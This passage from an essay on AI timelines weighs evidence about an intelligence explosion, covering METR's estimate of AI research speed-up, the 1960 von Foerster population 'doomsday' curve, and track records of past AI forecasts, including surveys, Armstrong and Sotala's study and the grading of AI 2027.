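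METR's figures also allow a rough estimate of k, the number of further improvements that each improvement triggers. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, people without AI would be making progress at 1.2 times the old rate. AI adds the other 0.8, or 40% of the total. If each improvement triggers the next ones quickly, k is about 0.4, well below 1, the level at which a chain of improvements sustains itself. Before METR's review, Cunningham and colleagues had estimated k at about 0.6 using a different method.

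Neither number is conclusive. My number is an average over all of AI's help so far, but an intelligence explosion depends on how much the next improvement adds, which could be more. Researchers may also get most of the benefit from this year's models next year, once they have learned to use them.

Rodriguez describes a compounding speed-up in which each successive two years' worth of progress would take less time, first one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. The table starts in October 2025 and compares this with a constant doubled pace and with a speed-up that ends after a year. Its entries are years of progress at the old rate.

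| Date | Old pace returns in October 2026 | Doubled pace continues | Speed-up compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| April 2027 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |
| July 2027 | 2.75 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Mid-August 2027 | 2.9 | 3.75 | 8 |
| October 2027 | 3 | 4 | no finite value |

The last column ends in a mathematical singularity in October 2027, so something would have to interrupt it before then. METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power for training and experiments that would stop progress within twelve months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Outsiders can't check this analysis because Anthropic removed it.

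All three columns are identical in October 2026, so METR's review can't distinguish them. By April 2027, six more months of index scores should distinguish the extreme cases, provided the scores include unreleased models, but they won't reveal a gentler acceleration. A year of data gave METR an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so a rise from 2 to 2.4 could go unnoticed for a long time.

Scores would be more useful if they were reported with the computing power behind each model. Researchers could then measure how much capability Anthropic gets from a fixed amount of computation, which would remove the jump that Ord worries about. If that measure kept improving faster and faster, the reason would have to be better ideas.

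A company could test the loop more directly by randomly assigning its newest model to some research teams and the previous one to others, then comparing how quickly they improve the next model. The speed-up would be compounding if each generation of AI gave the teams a larger boost than the last, and running out if the boosts shrank. Unlike METR's 2025 trial, this experiment wouldn't require anyone to work without AI, though the company would have to hold back some of its own teams.

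Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published figures on how the perplexity of its models has improved in the first stage of training, asked other companies to do the same, and suggested using the measure to pace development. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain about the next fragment of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. If several companies published this figure with dates and computing power, outsiders could see whether the first stage of training was improving faster. They would still miss any acceleration in the later training that turns a predictor of text into a reasoning model or an agent.

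Anthropic has most of the other data. McCandlish promised in November that the company would publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing. Mowshowitz would rather not wait and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

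## How earlier predictions have turned out

Anthropic keeps most of the evidence about its progress private, so outsiders have to decide how much to trust the people who interpret it. Forecasters have been predicting dates for machine intelligence for more than sixty years, and many of those dates have passed.

### Dates that have come due

In 1965 Good thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but they didn't. This one failure is weak evidence against him because he claimed only better than even odds, but it suggests that he had a clearer idea of how an intelligence explosion could happen than of when it would.

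The roboticist Hans Moravec's early forecast is more informative because part of it came true. In 1988 he estimated that matching a human brain would take about ten trillion calculations per second, and that supercomputers would reach this speed before 2010. They passed it by 2002, but nobody had a program that could make one as intelligent as a person. A decade after the first forecast, Moravec gave 2040 as the date for human-level machines, and that forecast can't be judged yet. His first forecast failed in the step from hardware to intelligence, which is also the weakest step in Kurzweil's argument.

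Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 still has four years left. His essay also gave a looser estimate of within thirty years, or by 2023, but the range is a fairer test of his prediction.

In a 2006 talk, Goertzel argued that people could reach a singularity in ten years if they really tried. Nobody spent close to what he wanted on AGI over the next decade, so he can say the condition was never met. That makes the forecast almost impossible to refute, and he should get very little credit or blame for it.

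### The population that was going to become infinite

The most precise of the old dates was Friday, 13 November 2026. It came from the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who in 1960 fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that people who can communicate make one another more productive, so a larger population should grow at a faster rate. If the growth rate is proportional to the population N, then dN/dt = aN², which has the same form as the equation that gives AI capability a mathematical singularity. Their best fit was

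N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. The denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, which is 13 November. The exact day was never meaningful, since the fit left the date uncertain by 5.5 years either way.

The curve matched the historical estimates with a typical error of 7%. Von Foerster and his colleagues also calculated that Charlemagne could have used the method to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The curve kept working for decades after they published it. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* reports that population was still above the curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted date.

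For the middle of 2020, with 6.37 years left, the formula gives a population of 28.6 billion (179 billion divided by 6.37^0.99, which is 6.25). The actual population was about 7.8 billion.

| Middle of year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.8 |

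The formula had to fail before its end date. It sets the yearly growth rate at 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which gives 1.5% for 1960 and nearly 16% for 2020. With one year left, the rate is 99%. About a quarter of all people are women of childbearing age, so each of them would have had to give birth about four times that year.

*End of the world in 2026?* blames the model's lack of any limit on resources. Such a limit would have mattered eventually, but population departed from the model's curve for a different reason. Growth has slowed since the 1960s mainly because birth rates fell, according to SEE Check (2024), a fact-checking network. For most of the 2,000 years in the data, more food and better tools led to more surviving children. Then people in richer countries started having smaller families, which broke that step of the feedback loop. Von Foerster could have seen almost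 no sign of this change in the earlier population totals.

He might reply that his forecast applied only if population kept growing as it had before. He wanted people to prevent that growth by having just over two children per family, and the world average is now a little over two. Similarly, a forecast of superintelligence that assumes no slowdown could help cause a slowdown that makes it wrong.

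AI might avoid the failure that stopped population growth, because a company with enough chips can make as many copies of a model as it wants. But another step could fail, even if the trend fits past data very well. For example, extra research labor might not produce extra discoveries when experiments are scarce.

### Ninety-five predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for patterns in a much larger collection of 257 predictions about AI, made since 1950 and gathered by researchers at the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, the stated year if they gave one with a 50% chance, and the median for a group of experts.

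The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was 16 to 25 years ahead, made in 21 of the 62 predictions labeled as expert and 13 of the other 33. Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. One explanation is that a date about twenty years away makes a forecaster's work seem important without risking embarrassment during their career.

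Armstrong and Sotala considered the experts' clustering only weak evidence of such a preference. Someone who expects AI in 300 years is less likely to publish a date, so published dates would lean toward the near future even without that preference. The collection apparently counts Michie's whole 1972 poll, in which most respondents expected a long wait, as a single prediction.

The most famous conclusion of Armstrong and Sotala's paper, that experts' predictions look just like everyone else's, was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the public data had no column for whether the forecaster was an expert. The column that Armstrong and Sotala seem to have used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than, for example, a model. As a result, Kurzweil, Good and Moravec were each counted as both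 experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by the forecasters' occupations.

| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

In the sparse data available, AGI researchers give early dates twice as often as other AI researchers, which fits the pattern in Müller and Bostrom's polls. Neither the data nor the polls show which group is more accurate.

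There are still good reasons to doubt experts on this question. People develop sound judgment when they make similar decisions repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody has had that kind of practice at predicting AGI. Armstrong and Sotala add that people can forecast steady work fairly well but not insights. Their example of an insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and they thought the problem's age hinted that a solution probably wasn't close. Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis fourteen years later. Armstrong and Sotala were right that insights are hard to predict, but the long history of failure was a poor guide as well.

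They also tested the Maes–Garreau law, the claim that people predict wonderful technologies will arrive just in time for them to benefit. In 1993 Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology noticed that colleagues who expected people to upload their minds to computers tended to expect it around their own seventieth birthdays. Kevin Kelly later named the law after her and the writer Joel Garreau. For 55 of the AI predictions, they could estimate when the forecaster would die. Only 12 of these, or 22%, put the arrival of AI within five years of that date. If the predictions had been scattered evenly over the thirty years before and after it, about 17% would have done so.

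This is good evidence against the strict version of the law, in which people predict that AI will arrive at the very end of their lives. It doesn't rule out wishful thinking, since someone who hopes to enjoy AI for decades would predict an earlier date. The law also can't explain the current disagreement, because almost everyone who argues about 2027 expects to be alive then.

### Experts who were too late

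More recent forecasts have often erred in the other direction. The AI Impacts surveys ask researchers about human-level AI and 32 specific milestones, and in 2023 Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the answers with what had happened. The 2016 panel did very well. It had placed six milestones too early and six too late, and only one outcome fell outside its 90% range. It also correctly predicted 2023 as the year when AI would write a good high-school history essay.

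The 2022 panel, with mostly different members, did much worse on the same questions. Nine milestones had arrived before its median date and none after. That comparison is slightly unfair, because the panel's earliest median date was 2024, so no milestone could have been late by the time Alexander checked. But the panel had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did. If its probabilities had been sound, only about three of the 32 milestones would ever arrive that early.

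AI had already met some of these milestones before the survey. For example, the panel expected a program to beat top poker professionals in 2027, but one had done so in 2019. Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something that had already happened. But ChatGPT, which OpenAI released three months after the survey closed, met five milestones that the panel had expected to take between four and ten years.

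Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds right for a problem of a given difficulty, regardless of when they are asked. The median shift in predicted dates between the two surveys was three years later, halfway between the six expected if everyone did this perfectly and the zero expected if everyone stuck to their original dates. On this account the 2016 panel was partly lucky, since someone who always answers "seven years" will look accurate whenever the event is seven years away.

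The largest error was in mathematics. The 2016 panel's median date for AI proving new theorems good enough for top journals was 2066, and the 2022 panel's was 2037. The proofs of autumn 2026 came more than a decade before even the second date. The researchers were too optimistic about some everyday tasks. In 2016 they expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best people by about 2021 and to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020. It had done neither when Alexander wrote.

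Forecasts for a single year have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports how 421 people did, most of them recruited through a newsletter about AI.

| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
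| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Half of these people expected machines that can do every task by 2030. As a group, they were far more bullish than most researchers, yet they still underestimated revenue by nearly half. Their success with benchmarks is a reason to put some trust in their predictions for the next year's benchmarks. It is little evidence about the singularity, because those who expected such machines after 2030 did just as well as those who expected them sooner.

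Metaculus forecasters, who have a longer record, clearly beat a simple statistical rule on 56 questions about AI, but Alexander reports that their advantage was smaller than on questions in general. The AI questions may have been harder. The annual State of AI Report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 forecasts for the year ahead. This tally is hard to interpret without knowing how likely each event seemed beforehand, since a forecaster can score 100% by predicting only what everyone expects.

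Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Errors, Insights and Lessons of Famous Artificial Intelligence Predictions*, studied five well-known cases and concluded that models do better than expert judgment. But one wrong number can still throw a model far off. Cotra's detailed 2020 model put transformative AI at around 2050. According to a retrospective by Alexander, which a commenter quotes under Lifland and Kokotajlo's post, she was close on spending and the price of computing but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate makes software 3.7 times as efficient and the second 243 times. She based the 30% figure mainly on an old image-recognition task for which researchers had already found the easy improvements.

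### The grading of AI 2027

Unlike most forecasters, the AI Futures Project has graded its own detailed scenario, *AI 2027*. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared numerical predictions from the scenario with events and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they said newer data pointed to about 75%. They judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on schedule.

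OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion that AI 2027 had predicted. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose much more slowly than predicted. The scenario had them rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached 74.5%.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, so their choices deserve scrutiny. They got the 65% by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions would have given a more favorable 75%, but seven of the fifteen were about computing power, which they considered less important. Time horizons are harder to judge, because progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of their original model but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph they had published, which contained an error but was all that most readers had seen.

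How much AI speeds up research is the most important quantity and the hardest to grade. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the speed-up was smaller than the scenario predicted. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that the low score came more from lowering their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start than from slow growth. Nine months later, METR's estimate for Anthropic put the speed-up ahead of the scenario's prediction.

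*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check from autumn 2025, found events only about a month behind the scenario's timeline. It relied heavily on the scenario's descriptions of products and companies, which are easier to grade generously than benchmark scores.

Kokotajlo also published an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021, before ChatGPT. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that someone who missed the date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed. Alexander worked on *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge, but anyone can check the old post. This record is the best reason to take Kokotajlo more seriously than the average forecaster, although with enough people writing scenarios, one of them was likely to do well.

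Neither record covers the most important prediction, the intelligence explosion, which the scenario places in 2027. Everything graded so far comes from earlier years. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* has the same limitation. It grades a 2024 essay that also predicted AGI by 2027, and it marks one claim about America's technical lead as wrong, but it still lists AGI as "open" and the intelligence explosion as "pending".

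### What forecasters stand to gain

AI companies can raise money and hire more easily if people believe superintelligence is near. They also risk little by setting ambitious targets. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reports that when Altman announced the goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, he added that OpenAI might completely fail to reach it. Anthropic has gone further, predicting "powerful AI", which it describes as smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but says a more precise one would have been better and argues that the prediction probably won't come true.

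Organizations that warn about AI have reasons to prefer early dates too, since an emergency attracts more attention from donors and journalists. One member of the *AI 2027* team could also profit from the progress the scenario warns about, because he came from a fund that had invested early in Anthropic.

Skeptics have interests of their own. LeCun runs a company developing the kind of system he recommends in place of language models. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on criticizing those models. Academics risk less embarrassment by predicting 2060 than 2028, because they will probably never have to defend the later date. Respondents to an anonymous survey gain nothing from being right and may answer in seconds.

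The best incentives reward accuracy. Metaculus forecasters earn points for it, and Marcus and Brundage have a bet. But these incentives work poorly for a singularity, because a forecast for 2045 can't be scored until then, and someone who correctly bets on a catastrophe may not survive to collect the winnings. Nearly everyone with a strong opinion has some interest in it, so readers can't find the right date by ignoring people with motives. They can give more weight to forecasts with published reasoning than to bare assertions, though motives also affect which data people choose to publish.

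### What a false alarm shows

*Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz's piece on the shorter timelines of November 2026, dismissed the record of earlier predictions: "Past predictive failures are not what is important." He is partly right. The first singularity can happen only once, so even if it comes in 2028, every prediction of an earlier date will have been wrong. We should therefore expect to see a long list of failures in 2026 whether the event is two years or two hundred years away.

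Past failures prove little by themselves. If all we know is that something hasn't happened in n years of trying, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that it still won't have happened after another m years at (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since about 1956, so n is 70. For the next ten years, the formula gives an 88% chance of failure (71/81) and a 12% chance of success. Anyone who thinks the chance of success is close to zero needs a further argument, such as that AI lacks a necessary ability that nobody knows how to supply.

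Failed predictions count against the methods that produced them. If comparing computers with brains led people to expect human-level machines by 2010, a similar comparison today deserves little confidence unless someone can explain what has changed. Von Foerster's mistake is a reason to distrust any date obtained by extending an accelerating curve to infinity.

The newest forecasts rely partly on how much AI already contributes to AI research. Nobody could have used this method in 1965 or 2006, because AI contributed almost nothing then, so it has no successes yet and no long history of false alarms. Its first real test is close. If companies don't deliberately slow down and 2027 ends without an AI that can replace the best human researchers, the AI Futures forecasters will have been wrong about an outcome they all considered more likely than not.
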